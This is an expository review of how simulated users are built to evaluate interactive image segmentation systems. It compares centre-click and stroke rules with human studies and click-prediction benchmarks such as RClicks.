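The paper's equation seems to be missing the minus sign. Without it, central pixels would have higher weights, the opposite of what McGuinness and O'Connor intended. In a region with a greatest depth of 10, a straight step has a weight of about 0.90 at the edge and 0.37 along the middle. A route through the middle can therefore be almost two and a half times as long and still have a lower total weight. The resulting strokes follow the middle of the region, but McGuinness and O'Connor thought them less smooth than human ones and suggested blurring the path slightly.

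The choice of strategy changed how the tested systems ranked. Seeded region growing finished slightly ahead of SIOX with Strategy 1, but with Strategy 2 its average IoU after 100 steps was only 0.73, against 0.81 for SIOX. It led again with Strategies 3 and 4, scoring 0.91 and 0.92, while SIOX scored 0.87 with both. McGuinness and O'Connor attributed the drop with Strategy 2 to marks being placed closer to the edges of error regions, and the recovery to strokes covering many more pixels. They recommended Strategy 4 for practical use.

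Later researchers draw strokes in simpler ways. Several of the medical systems that Marinov and colleagues reviewed thin the error region to its centre line and use that line as a scribble. *RoadGIE* (2026), a paper on finding roads in aerial images, picks three random points in an error region and fits a smooth curve to them.

### Random seeds

In *Simulation of User Interaction for Performance Evaluation of Interactive Image Segmentation Methods*, Moschidis and Graham described two types of user for three-dimensional scans, neither of which aims for the middle. They assumed that a hurried user clicks anywhere, so their program picked voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) at random from the whole object and the whole background. They assumed that a careful user clicks near the boundary, so the program picked foreground voxels from the object's surface and background voxels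 from the layer just outside it. To imitate imprecision, they moved the chosen points in random directions by 1 to 256 positions.

Moschidis and Graham's careful user places seeds on the object's boundary, which Kohli and colleagues expected people to avoid. Moschidis and Graham presented this behavior as a hypothesis and had no recordings of users to support it. They tested three systems on one brain scan, with 1 to 30 seeds, and found lower accuracy with boundary seeds than with random ones, possibly because a voxel on the surface often mixes two tissues and its brightness is typical of neither. Their program took seeds from the ground truth without using the system's errors, which makes it a non-iterative robot user.

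A robot user that helps train a neural network should place its inputs in many locations, so that the network learns to handle them. Amrehn and colleagues describe two robot users from the early years of deep interactive segmentation. The one by Xu and colleagues (2016) places foreground and background points at random but keeps them a minimum distance apart. It takes the background points either from a 20-pixel margin around the object or from the whole background. Amrehn and colleagues tested it with 1, 5 or 10 points of each kind.

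The robot user by Wang and colleagues (2017) clicks at random inside wrongly labelled regions and ignores regions below a minimum size. Amrehn and colleagues set this minimum at 10, 20, 30 or 40 pixels. With a minimum of 10 pixels, the robot would ignore the 3-by-3 block and click anywhere in the strip. With a minimum of 20, it would ignore both patches and leave the labelling of the dog unfinished.

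### Recent designs

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is a promptable model that returns a mask for almost any object a user clicks on or draws a box around. Marinov and colleagues report that SAM's training used clicks chosen uniformly from the mislabeled pixels, so a pixel at the edge of an error was as likely to be clicked as one in the middle. Tests of such models may use a different rule. *SelectAnyTree* describes its procedure as SAM-style evaluation, but its simulated user clicks the point farthest from the error region's boundary in both training and testing.

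*MEOW* (Winter, Wimmer and colleagues, 2026) combines random choice with a preference for the middle. A "virtual user" tests its system, which segments three-dimensional medical scans. The virtual user first clicks the centre of the scanned volume, which the researchers position on the object. It then counts the missed voxels and the surplus voxels. If there are more surplus voxels, it makes a background click next; otherwise, it makes a foreground click. To place the click, it picks 32 random positions among the errors of that kind, excluding voxels that already carry the label, and chooses the one farthest from the edge. It stops at a Dice score of 0.95 or after 8 clicks.

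Counting all errors of one kind together can give a different result from finding the largest region. If a mask has one surplus patch of 16 pixels and twenty missing tufts of one pixel each, Kohli and colleagues' rule makes a background click on the patch. The virtual user makes a foreground click on a tuft, because there are 20 missing pixels in total and only 16 surplus ones.

The next table shows six rules applied to the missing strip and block. Each percentage is the chance that the next click lands in that place, assuming the virtual user picks its 32 positions independently.

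| Rule | Strip | Block | Exact centre of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest area, then deepest pixel (Kohli and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greatest depth (*RBA*) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, weighted by depth (McGuinness and O'Connor's Strategy 2) | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Random, all wrong pixels equally likely (SAM's training) | 64% | 36% | 4% |
| Random, ignoring regions under 10 pixels (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
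| Deepest of 32 random positions (Winter and colleagues) | 18% | 82% | 73% |

In patches this small, 32 attempts are usually enough to find the centre, so the virtual user mostly behaves like a rule that chooses by depth. In a region of thousands of voxels, its clicks would vary more and often miss the exact centre.

Newer models accept inputs that none of these rules can produce. *SAM 3* (2025) keeps the visual prompts of its predecessor, SAM 2, and adds text and example images. A distance transform, which finds the middle of an error, can't determine which words a person would type. *NegROI* compared its click-based system with others that also needed text, and produced that text by putting the name of the object's class into a fixed template. The text therefore didn't respond to the system's errors as the clicks did.

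### What the rules take for granted

Every rule that corrects errors requires the ground truth. *RBA* points out that a real user does not have it. The program measures every error to the pixel, including errors too faint for a person to notice. In a three-dimensional scan, it also immediately finds the largest error anywhere in the volume. In the blocks of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels that Winter and colleagues used, a doctor might have to scroll through more than a hundred slices to find the same error.

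Most robot users also never make a mistake. McGuinness and O'Connor's program takes foreground marks only from the object and background marks only from outside it, although their volunteers were less careful. McGuinness and O'Connor defended this partly because the volunteers preferred predictable systems, and a system that overrides a user's marks to correct possible slips is less predictable. That is a reason to build systems that follow the user's marks, but it doesn't show how well such a system works when a person clicks in the wrong place.

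The robot users described here also only add marks, even when a correct click makes the mask worse. In one of the ultrasound tests, the first corrective click lowered MedSAM2's average IoU from 71.5% to 68.6% and SAM 2's from 73.1% to 66.6%. Both recovered by the third click. A person who saw the mask get worse might undo the click or try a different place, but the simulated session continued.

Counting steps treats every input as equal work. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, although their timings contradicted it. McGuinness and O'Connor justified it by arguing that the average effort per mark should be stable across users, citing the central limit theorem, which describes how averages stabilise as samples grow. But even a stable average for people may not equal the effort of one simulated step, which can be a dot, a long curve or, as with the strip, 16 separate pixels marked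 at once. *SCISSR* (2026), a paper on segmenting surgical images, counts rounds instead. In each round, the systems that accept clicks receive one in the centre of every error region, so a mask with ten separate errors gets ten clicks but adds only one to the count.

The researcher also decides when the robot user stops. Kohli and colleagues set a limit of 20 dots and checked that this brought the error of improved GrabCut below 1.5% on 68% of the photographs and below 2.5% on 98%. McGuinness and O'Connor allowed 100 steps in their experiment but recommended 60 for future tests, because accuracy changed little after that and few volunteers had made more marks. *SAMI3D-DW* always uses five corrective clicks after an initial box, and states that its protocol does not reproduce real users' imprecision, timing, variability or decisions about when to stop.

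A low click limit can hide large differences between systems. Winter and colleagues tested six systems on scans of mice, counting the clicks each needed to reach a Dice score of 0.90 and recording a failure as 8, the maximum. Three of the six averaged 7.99 clicks, so they almost always failed. Their final Dice scores were 0.54, 0.69 and 0.71, so one was much further from a usable mask than the other two.

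The ultrasound paper has a similar but smaller problem, because it measured accuracy only after 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 corrective clicks. Its own model, starting from a box, had an average IoU of 79.5% after one click and 81.0% after three, so the paper recorded three clicks, or 10 seconds of work, to reach 80%. Interpolating between those two scores gives 1.67 clicks, so two would probably have been enough, cutting the time to 8 seconds.

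## Whether robot users and people produce the same results

In 2009, Nickisch and colleagues said the centre-click rule behaved like a novice user, but they had not yet compared it with one. Kohli and colleagues later made that comparison with 12 people, and McGuinness and O'Connor compared their four strategies with the work of 20 volunteers. Both studies ran the same systems with real and simulated users and compared the scores, the most direct check listed in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*.

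### Twelve people and the centre-click rule

Six of Kohli and colleagues' twelve participants knew some computer vision but nothing about the algorithms in the test. The other six could use a computer but had no expertise in the field. Each person segmented ten photographs, which the researchers had picked at random from their set of 50. They segmented each photograph with three systems, in random order: GrabCut, the improved version that deletes stray patches, and the simplified version that learns the object's colours only once.

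The screen showed the photograph with a few opening strokes and the system's current outline. Next to it was the object, already cut out using the ground truth, and people had to make the outline match. They could add up to 20 round dots, or press "Next" as soon as they were satisfied. They chose only where the dots went. The program set each dot's size by the robot user's rule and used the ground truth to label it as foreground or background.

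Half the participants began with one set of opening strokes and half with another. The table shows the average penalty for wrong pixels, which is zero up to an error of 1.5% and then rises towards 5.

| System | People, group 1 | Robot user, group 1 strokes | People, group 2 | Robot user, group 2 strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved GrabCut | 0.442 ± 0.090 | 0.00 | 0.422 ± 0.237 | 0.00 |
| GrabCut | 0.610 ± 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.871 ± 0.132 | 0.069 |
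| Simplified GrabCut | 0.896 ± 0.079 | 0.476 | 1.055 ± 0.163 | 0.296 |

The systems are in the same order in all four columns, so the robot user had rank agreement with both groups. It did not have result agreement, because its penalties were much lower than people's for every system. The gaps between systems also differed in size. In group 2, the largest gap for people was between improved and ordinary GrabCut (0.449), but the robot user's gap between those two systems was almost zero (0.069).

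Kohli and colleagues call these figures final errors but use the same symbol for an average over the whole session. The figures almost certainly describe the end of each session, because a session average of 0.00 would require an error below 1.5% from the first dot onwards.

The robot user's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the penalty rises steeply once the error exceeds 1.5%. There is no penalty for an error of 1.5%, but the penalty is 0.87 at 1.6% and 2.78 at 2%. If every photograph had ended with the same error, the average penalties for simplified GrabCut, 0.896 for people and 0.476 for the robot user, would correspond to errors of about 1.60% and 1.55%, a difference of about 20 pixels in the largest photographs. But people's average could also come from two photographs in ten with 3.6% of their pixels wrong and eight with no penalty. The averages don't show whether people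 did slightly worse on every photograph or much worse on a few.

### When people stopped

For about the first seven dots, people and the robot user had similar errors. After that, the robot user's error kept falling while people's levelled off. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to people stopping once they were satisfied.

The number of dots supports their explanation. The six people in group 2 placed 1,404 dots in 180 sessions (six people, ten photographs, three systems), an average of 7.8 per session out of a possible 20. The final scores therefore compare about eight human dots with as many as 20 from the robot user. A robot user that stopped when people did would probably have scored much closer to them, so the figures in the table are a poor measure of how well the centre-click rule imitates where people place dots.

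People most often pressed "Next" when the error was between 1 and 1.5%, which matches the limit that Kohli and colleagues had already set for a penalty of zero. However, many sessions ended outside that range. If everyone had stopped below 1.5%, people's average penalties would all have been zero.

The range also depends on the size of the pictures. Kohli and colleagues had shrunk their photographs to about 38,800 pixels at most. If an object's outline is 400 pixels long, a one-pixel mistake all the way around it affects about 1% of the picture. Many of the accepted masks may therefore have been off by little more than a pixel along the edge, which is hard to see and tedious to fix. In a photograph with twice the width and height, the same one-pixel mistake would affect only 0.5%. Anyone who wants a robot user to stop where people do would need to measure people's stopping point again for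 their own pictures and task. People in this study could also see the correct cut-out, and someone with only a mental picture of the result might stop sooner or keep making changes for longer.

### How close the dots came to the centre

Kohli and colleagues also used the 1,404 dots to check whether people aim for the middle of an error. For each dot, they divided its distance from the edge of the error region by the greatest distance possible in that region. If the deepest pixel in the dog's missing tail is 10 pixels from the edge, a dot on that pixel has a ratio of 1, a dot 8 pixels from the edge has a ratio of 0.8, and a dot on the edge has a ratio of 0. Dots placed by the centre-click rule always have a ratio of 1.

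People's average ratios were 0.89 with simplified GrabCut, 0.83 with GrabCut and 0.85 with improved GrabCut. Random clicks would average about 0.33 in a large round region and 0.5 in a long, straight strip, so people were clearly aiming away from the edges. This is the study's best evidence for the centre-click rule, because position was the only thing participants controlled completely.

The ratio measures only depth, so two dots at opposite ends of the tail could both score 1 if they were on its middle line. Very small regions raise the average because a dot can hardly miss the middle. In the 2-by-8-pixel strip from the earlier example, any dot scores 1. The ratio is also calculated within whichever region the person chose, so the averages don't show how often people chose the largest error, as the centre-click rule always does. Antonov and colleagues' much larger collection of clicks allows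 a closer look at position.

### How much a matching order proves

Kohli and colleagues concluded that the matching order supports using the robot user to evaluate segmentation systems. But the test was easy to pass, because with only three systems, a random ranking would match people's order one time in six. The second group adds less evidence than a full replication would, because it used the same systems and photographs.

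The order was also easy to predict. All three systems are versions of GrabCut. The improved one adds a clean-up step, and the simplified one leaves out the colour updates. Almost any reasonable test would rank them as people did, and Kohli and colleagues themselves call the robot user's ranking "expected". They report no comparison with a robot user that places its dots at random, which would have been a useful control because it can run on all three systems. If it had produced the same order, the match with people's ranking would be weak evidence for the centre-click rule in particular.

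Their geodesic system came last with the robot user, but they left it out of the study with people, so nobody knows whether people would have ranked it last too. Including it would have made for a harder test, since it works differently from the other systems. They had already warned that the centre-click rule might not suit such systems.

The restricted interface also limits the conclusion. It suited a controlled experiment because it isolated the choice of position, but it removed several ways people could have differed from the robot user. Nobody could draw a long stroke, pick a brush that was too big, or label a piece of carpet as dog. The program gave every dot the correct label, so a badly placed dot could waste a turn but never give the system false information. The results therefore apply to people who already know the right answer, mark only with dots and never mislabel anything.

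### Twenty volunteers and four strategies

McGuinness and O'Connor gave people much more freedom, as McGuinness describes in *Image Segmentation, Evaluation, and Applications* (2009). Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science or engineering graduates, and none was an expert in interactive segmentation. They practised on sample images and then worked in their own time, for about three hours each. They received a written instruction for each object, such as "Extract the penguin. Include feet and tail." They could draw strokes of any shape, change the brush size, zoom in and undo mistakes, and they decided for themselves what was foreground and background.

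The volunteers used seeded region growing, SIOX, interactive graph cuts and a system that repeatedly merges similar neighbouring regions and records the merges as a binary partition tree. The researchers divided the 100 objects into four sets and rotated the systems among them, so that nobody segmented the same object twice and five people segmented each object with each system. This produced 2,000 sessions and more than 40,000 masks.

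The next table compares the volunteers' average final IoU with that of the four simulation strategies. Strategy 1 always marks the deepest error, Strategy 2 picks a random spot, favoring deep ones, and Strategies 3 and 4 draw strokes between random points. The last two columns show how closely each strategy's IoU tracked the volunteers', first along the average session curve and then from object to object.

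| User | Partition trees | Graph cuts | Region growing | SIOX | Correlation, average curves | Correlation, single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | | |
| Strategy 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Strategy 4 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

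Except for Strategy 2, the simulators scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the volunteers. That is fairly close, considering that the volunteers had two minutes per object and the simulators had up to 100 steps. Kohli and colleagues' study found a difference in the same direction.

The test with four systems was less strict than its 24 possible rankings suggest (three systems have only six), because most of the comparisons were easy. Partition trees and graph cuts tied for first place among the volunteers, and every strategy put both well ahead of the other two systems. Only the order of region growing and SIOX distinguished the good strategies from the bad one.

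### Why the average curves agree so well

McGuinness and O'Connor calculated correlations in two ways. First, they averaged accuracy over all objects after each of the first 60 steps and compared the resulting curves for people and simulators. Across both IoU and their separate score for the object's border, these correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. Second, they checked whether the individual objects with low accuracy for people also had low accuracy for the simulator. These correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.82.

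The first set is higher partly because accuracy nearly always rises quickly at the start of a session and then levels off. Any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly. Suppose people's average IoU over five steps is 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.78, while a simulator's is 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95. The correlation is 0.99, although the simulator is ahead by 0.10 to 0.20 at every step. A tester relying on the simulator would predict that people need two marks to reach an IoU of 0.75, when they need four.

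Averaging also hides differences between simulated and real users on individual objects. If a simulator does far too well on the penguin and far too badly on the tiger, the errors can cancel out. Comparing the curves also matches a person's tenth mark with the simulator's tenth step, even if one is a quick dot and the other a long stroke.

The second set of correlations is the better guide to whether a simulator finds the same things difficult as people do. With a correlation of 0.51, a straight-line prediction from the simulator's scores would account for about 26% of the variation in people's scores, and with 0.82, about 67%. In his thesis, McGuinness also reports Kendall's tau values of 0.50 to 0.62. Ignoring ties, this means that people and the simulator agreed on which of two results was better in roughly 75 to 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

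Even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1, because each human score is the average of only five people, who had different skills and made different mistakes. Comparing some of the volunteers with the others would have shown how high a correlation is realistic, but neither the thesis nor the later paper reports such a comparison. Without one, we can't tell whether 0.68 is mediocre or close to the best possible result.

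In the thesis's SIOX results, seven of the ten objects whose borders people outlined most accurately were also among the ten best for Strategy 4. Five of the ten worst objects were the same. Chance would give about one match in each list. But the simulator scored higher than the volunteers on all seven shared easy objects and lower on all five shared hard ones. On one hard object, people's border accuracy averaged 0.46 and the simulator's 0.16. A simulator can therefore overestimate accuracy on easy pictures and underestimate it on difficult ones, while its overall average looks about right.

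### A more lifelike feature, a less lifelike result

McGuinness and O'Connor added randomness in Strategy 2 to imitate the variation between people, but the results became less like people's. With Strategy 2, SIOX was well ahead of region growing throughout the session. Among the volunteers, SIOX had only a slight lead early on, and region growing overtook it after about a minute and produced slightly better final masks.

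Kohli and colleagues' depth ratios suggest that Strategy 2 went wrong by placing its marks too far from the centre of a region. People in their study averaged 0.83 to 0.89. Strategy 2 favours deeper pixels but averages only 0.5 in a large round region and about 0.67 in a long strip, while Strategy 1 always scores 1. People's marks do vary, but they seem to have been closer to the exact centre than to Strategy 2's scattered marks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and tools, but it fits McGuinness and O'Connor's own explanation that Strategy 2's marks fell too near the edges.

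Strategies 3 and 4 use the same random rule for the ends of their strokes, but region growing came first again under both, and they had the highest correlations with people on most measures, so randomness itself wasn't the problem. Variation can be worse than none if the simulated user makes the wrong kind of mark or varies it by the wrong amount.

The correlations across individual objects would not have revealed the problem. For final IoU, the correlation was 0.53 for Strategy 2 and 0.51 for Strategy 1, so the strategy that reversed the order of two systems looked slightly better. Two simulators can separate easy objects from hard ones about equally well even if one of them scores one system too high or too low on nearly every object.

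Strategy 1's success was also fragile. In the 2009 thesis, it gave SIOX a final IoU of 0.86 and region growing 0.85, the reverse of their order in the later paper. The two descriptions of the strategy differ mainly in where the opening background marks go, which is as far from the object as possible in the thesis and in the middle of the background in the paper. That change may have been enough to reverse the order of two systems that scored nearly the same. Even in the paper, region growing needed about 60 steps to match SIOX under Strategy 1, and most volunteers made fewer marks than that.

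Zerhoudi found a similarly loose link between realism and usefulness in search. Across simulators on two collections of search sessions, the measure of realism that best predicted correct rankings of systems was how closely simulated clicks matched real ones in how far down the results list they fell. Its absolute correlation with ranking accuracy was 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. On one of the collections alone, the correlation was 0.75. More realistic simulators tended to rank systems better, but a developer could not rely on any single realistic feature to improve a ranking.

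### What to leave to people

McGuinness and O'Connor advise researchers to use simulated users during early development and, if possible, to run a study with people for the final comparison. If that isn't feasible, they consider an imperfect simulation more informative than no test.

The evidence supports using robot users to compare early variants and real people for the final comparison. Early variants often differ a lot, and both studies found that tests with robot users can detect large differences. The systems left for the final comparison tend to be close, so small changes in a simulator can reverse their order. In search, Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly found that their simulator's rankings matched official assessments wherever systems differed clearly in quality. For interactive segmentation, Antonov and colleagues estimate that the centre-click rule understates the number of clicks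 by 5 to 29%, depending on the system and the pictures. An error that varies this much can change the order of two systems only a few per cent apart.

Tests with people can also reveal differences that accuracy scores don't measure. McGuinness's volunteers got equally good results from graph cuts and partition trees, at almost the same speed, yet most of them preferred graph cuts. They explained that a small mark changed only the area around it with graph cuts, but sometimes caused a large and unexpected change with partition trees. Volunteers also rated region growing above SIOX (3.47 to 2.79 out of 5), even though region growing took them 12 seconds longer per object, because SIOX was so hard to correct after a bad start. A test with a robot user can measure how much of a mask changes after each mark, but the tester would first have to know that people care about this.

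If people are brought in only at the end, the simulated tests may already have eliminated the system they would have done best with. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026), a study of models that segment bones and implants in CT scans, first tested the models with perfect prompts taken from the reference masks. It then tested only the Pareto-optimal models, meaning those that no other model beat on one criterion without losing on another, with prompts from people. This design saves a great deal of work and shows how much worse the chosen models perform when a person supplies the input, but it can't show whether a rejected model would have done better with human prompts. Testing a few of the rejected models with people as well would give some idea of how often the first stage eliminates the wrong one.

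## Whether simulated clicks land where people click

The centre-click rule assumes that people click near the middle of an error. Kohli and colleagues' evidence for this is 1,404 dots from six people. Two later collections, one of more than 20 million clicks and one of 475,544, suggest that people often click well away from the centre.

### A hundred full-time annotators

In *Large Scale Interactive Object Segmentation With Human Annotators*, Benenson and colleagues first used simulated annotators to decide what kind of click to ask people for. They started with masks, averaging 65% IoU, that a network had drawn from a box around each object. In each of three rounds, the simulated annotator made three corrective clicks and a second network redrew the mask. Clicks in the centres of error regions raised the average IoU to 80%, while clicks on their boundaries raised it to only 77%, even though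 the second network had trained on boundary clicks.

The simulated clicks included small random slips, which may explain part of the gap. A 3-pixel slip usually stays inside the error if the click was aimed at its centre, but may land on the wrong side if the click was aimed at the boundary.

The size of the slips mattered as much as where the annotator aimed. Compared with perfectly placed clicks, slips with a standard deviation of 3 pixels lowered the final IoU by 3%, and slips of 6 pixels lowered it by 7%. Ignoring small errors also lowered the IoU, by 3% when the errors ignored were under 20 by 20 pixels and by 8% when they were under 30 by 30. Benenson and colleagues concluded that two published systems could differ by about 5% just because their testers had made different assumptions about users.

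100 full-time human annotators corrected the masks of 2.5 million objects. Each object went through up to three rounds, several days apart, with at most four clicks per round. The instructions told annotators to click near the centre of an error, but their clicks were spread almost uniformly inside the error regions, so the researchers changed their simulated annotator to match.

Uniform clicks are very different from the clicks Kohli and colleagues observed. Their participants' average depth ratios were 0.83 to 0.89, but only 4% of uniform clicks in a large round region would have a ratio above 0.8.

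However, Benenson and colleagues mention the uniform clicks only in passing and give no measurements of them. The instructions may also have caused some of the spread, because annotators had to distribute several clicks across a large error. About 80% of the clicked regions received one click, 15% two, 4% three and 1% four. More than a third of all clicks were therefore in regions with at least two, and those clicks could not all be in the centre.

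The centre-click rule also says to start with the largest error, and the campaign supports this half of the rule better. About 60% of the clicks followed a roughly large-to-small order and 30% followed it exactly, whereas four clicks in random order would follow it exactly only once in 24 times.

The annotators were much less willing to stop than Kohli and colleagues' participants. They used all four clicks in 70% of their visits to an object and accepted the mask unchanged in only 2%, often clicking on tiny details. They needed about 8 seconds to make the first click and 3 more for each click after that, but rounds with four clicks took less time than rounds with three. The researchers suggested that people needed extra time to decide against a fourth click, but as Sporring points out, the campaign did not test this hypothesis.

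### Five ways to show people the target

A researcher who wants natural clicks has to tell people which object to select, but showing them its outline may influence where they click. Antonov and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the target on 100 photographs, with different people for each:

- a written description;
- a cut-out of the object, in its original position on a grey background;
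- the same cut-out, which then moved to the top left corner;
- a black-and-white silhouette;
- the whole photograph with a green border around the object.

Participants saw the photograph for 1.5 seconds, the target for 2 seconds (2.5 for a written description), and the photograph again for 1.5 seconds before they could click. The researchers treated the written description as the unbiased version because it doesn't show the object's shape. They couldn't use it for the whole collection because words often identify a target ambiguously, especially when it is a patch of a mask that needs correcting.

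In early tests with silhouettes, people tended to click the geometric centre, so a study that uses silhouettes could make the rule of placing simulated clicks at the centre look more realistic than it is.

### Comparing two sets of clicks

The researchers used three measures of how far apart the set of clicks from each display was from the set from the written description. The first two express distances as fractions of the object's width and height.

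The pairwise distance is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap between two clicks, one from each set, averaged over every such pair. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the clicks in one set would have to move to match the other set.

Suppose half the people click on a dog's head, at 0.2 of the dog's width, and half on its hindquarters, at 0.8, all at the same height. An exact copy of these clicks has a Wasserstein distance of 0, while a simulator that always clicks the middle, at 0.5, has a distance of 0.3. The pairwise distance is 0.3 in both cases, because half the pairs in the exact copy match a click on the head with one on the hindquarters, 0.6 away. A low pairwise distance is therefore weak evidence that a simulator reproduces people's variety.

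The third measure, the two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, divides the picture into four quarters around a point and compares the share of each set's clicks in each quarter. It repeats this for other points and keeps the largest difference. In the example, half of the people's clicks lie to the left of 0.3 and none of the central clicks do, a difference of 0.5. The test then estimates the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Antonov and colleagues counted the two sets as matching when this probability was above 5%. The score is the share of pictures on which the sets matched.

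| Display, compared with the written description | Share matching | Wasserstein distance | Pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | 0.58 | 0.042 | 0.242 |
| Moved cut-out | 0.56 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
| Silhouette | 0.41 | 0.048 | 0.246 |
| Green border | 0.37 | 0.051 | 0.258 |

Clicks for the ordinary cut-out came closest to those for the written description, though only slightly closer than clicks for the moved one. The ordinary cut-out's clicks still differed detectably from the description's on 42% of the photographs.

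The researchers used the cut-out for the rest of the collection, which covered five sets of photographs and included clicks from computers and phones. Of the 475,544 clicks, 185,349 were first clicks on an object. The other 290,195 were corrections to masks that three systems had produced from those first clicks. For each picture, people corrected the best mask whose IoU was no more than 0.95.

### A model that predicts clicks

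Antonov and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict where people would click. The network takes the photograph, the target mask and the current errors, and gives each pixel a probability of being the next click. They made the training examples by blurring the real clicks into smooth maps, so that pixels near many clicks had high values.

They compared the network with three simpler methods on photographs it had not seen in training. One method made every pixel of the target area equally likely to be clicked, and another favoured pixels deeper inside the area, much like McGuinness and O'Connor's Strategy 2. The third used a saliency model, which predicts where people look in a picture.

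| Method | Share matching people's clicks | Wasserstein distance | Pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels equally likely | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Deeper pixels more likely | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Saliency model | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Trained network | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.14 means the test found no significant difference between the depth-based clicks and people's clicks for 14% of the objects. For the trained network, the figure was 55%. The test compares whole sets of clicks, so this isn't the share of clicks the network predicted correctly. A perfect simulator should score about 0.95, because the test wrongly reports a difference about 5% of the time.

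Real people's clicks score well below 0.95 when conditions change. Clicks made on computers matched those made on phones for 62 to 70% of objects, depending on the picture set. The network's 0.55 is not far below that range. However, the test detects fewer differences when it has fewer clicks to compare, so scores from different experiments are only roughly comparable.

The network's advantage was smaller on the other four sets of photographs, where it scored 0.48 to 0.50 and the depth-based method scored 0.22 to 0.26. The network was trained only on pictures from the fifth set, TETRIS.

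The 0.14 is also not a score for the centre-click rule, which always chooses a single point, while the depth-based method scatters its clicks. Antonov and colleagues report that the rule's point is usually close to a spot where many people click. For some objects it is far from any such spot, and for others people favour several places and the rule can represent only one.

### What happens to the scores

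RClicks, a new benchmark, uses the network to simulate users. At each step, it sorts the possible clicks from least to most likely and divides them into ten groups, each with 10% of the total probability. One simulated user takes all its clicks from the least likely group, another from the next group, and so on. The benchmark estimates how many clicks people would need to reach an IoU of 0.90, up to a maximum of 20, by averaging over the ten simulated users.

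The tests covered 33 versions of 11 systems, the newest being SAM 2.1 from 2024. On the three main picture sets, the systems needed 5 to 29% more clicks with predicted clicks than with the centre-click rule. Users whose clicks all came from the least likely group needed 3 to 79% more clicks than those whose clicks all came from the most likely group.

The range of 5 to 29% is easy to misread because the researchers calculated the percentage for each object before averaging. If one object goes from 1 click to 2 and another from 10 to 9, the average change is +45%, although the total stays at 11 clicks. The table compares this average of percentages with the change in the average number of clicks.

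| System and picture set | Clicks, centre rule | Clicks, predicted | Change in average | Average change per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest SimpleClick, TETRIS | 4.66 | 5.49 | +18% | +29% |
| GPCIS, COCO | 4.05 | 4.74 | +17% | +26% |
| CFR-ICL, DAVIS | 4.24 | 4.53 | +7% | +9% |
| Largest SAM 2, DAVIS | 4.30 | 4.39 | +2% | +8% |
| Largest SAM, TETRIS | 2.66 | 2.66 | 0% | +6% |
| Largest SimpleClick, COCO | 2.65 | 2.57 | −3% | +6% |

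Across all the systems on these three sets, the average changed by between −3% and +18%. Someone planning the total cost of a large annotation project should therefore expect a smaller increase than 5 to 29%, and for some systems no increase.

The last row of the table reflects a weakness of the centre-click rule. The largest SimpleClick model failed to reach the target within 20 clicks on 24 COCO objects with that rule, compared with an average of 14.5 with predicted clicks. More varied clicks probably succeed on some objects where the centre-click rule keeps making similar, ineffective corrections.

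The 79% figure is for GPCIS on COCO and compares two extremes. A person whose clicks followed the predicted probabilities would choose from the least likely group about one time in ten, not at every step. The figure is therefore a better measure of a system's sensitivity to click position than of the difference between two users. SAM 2 and SAM 2.1 were less sensitive than many older systems, with differences of 3 to 16%.

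The two kinds of simulated user produced very similar rankings of the systems, but not always the same winner. On DAVIS, CFR-ICL needed the fewest clicks under the centre-click rule, and the largest SAM 2 model needed the fewest with predicted clicks. The runner-up needed only 0.04 more clicks in the first case and 0.05 more in the second.

The benchmark replaces one simulated user with another, so its results depend on how closely the network's clicks match people's. Antonov and colleagues could check this only for the first click. For the smallest SAM 2 on TETRIS, real and predicted first clicks both gave an average IoU of 45.9%, while the centre-click rule gave 47.7%. The results matched less closely for the largest SAM on GrabCut, a much smaller set of pictures, where real clicks gave 75.2%, the centre-click rule 73.4% and predicted clicks 72.9%. Across all the systems and picture sets,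 results with real and predicted first clicks were strongly correlated.

### Limits of the crowdsourced clicks

The workers had little reason to choose a good position. They earned two cents for ten clicks, or about $1.50 an hour, and a quick click anywhere inside the object paid as much as a carefully placed one. They also never saw what a system did with their click. Someone editing her own photograph sees the result at once and has to do extra work if she places a click poorly.

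The workers also knew exactly which pixels made up the target because they had just seen it cut out. In the correction round, the display had to show them the error, so we cannot tell from the data which error they would have noticed or fixed first.

The 290,195 corrective clicks have the same problem as any recorded session, so only the first clicks can test a new system directly. People made only one round of corrections, so the benchmark also depends on the assumption that the network's predictions remain accurate many steps later, when the remaining errors may look quite different.

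The network doesn't account for which system the person is using, either. It predicts the same clicks for the same errors whether the user is new to the system or has learned how it responds. Antonov and colleagues add that people may click differently on medical or satellite images.

### Later tests with people

Many developers still simulate clicks with rules that aim for the middle of an error. *SkipClick* (2025) tests its system for segmenting winter sports pictures with clicks on the pixel deepest inside the wrongly segmented area, but adds random clicks during training because real people would choose other positions. *UniPro* clicks the centroid of the largest error, arguing that this better reflects how users correct large mistakes in medical images. The two large click collections cannot confirm this because neither covers medical images.

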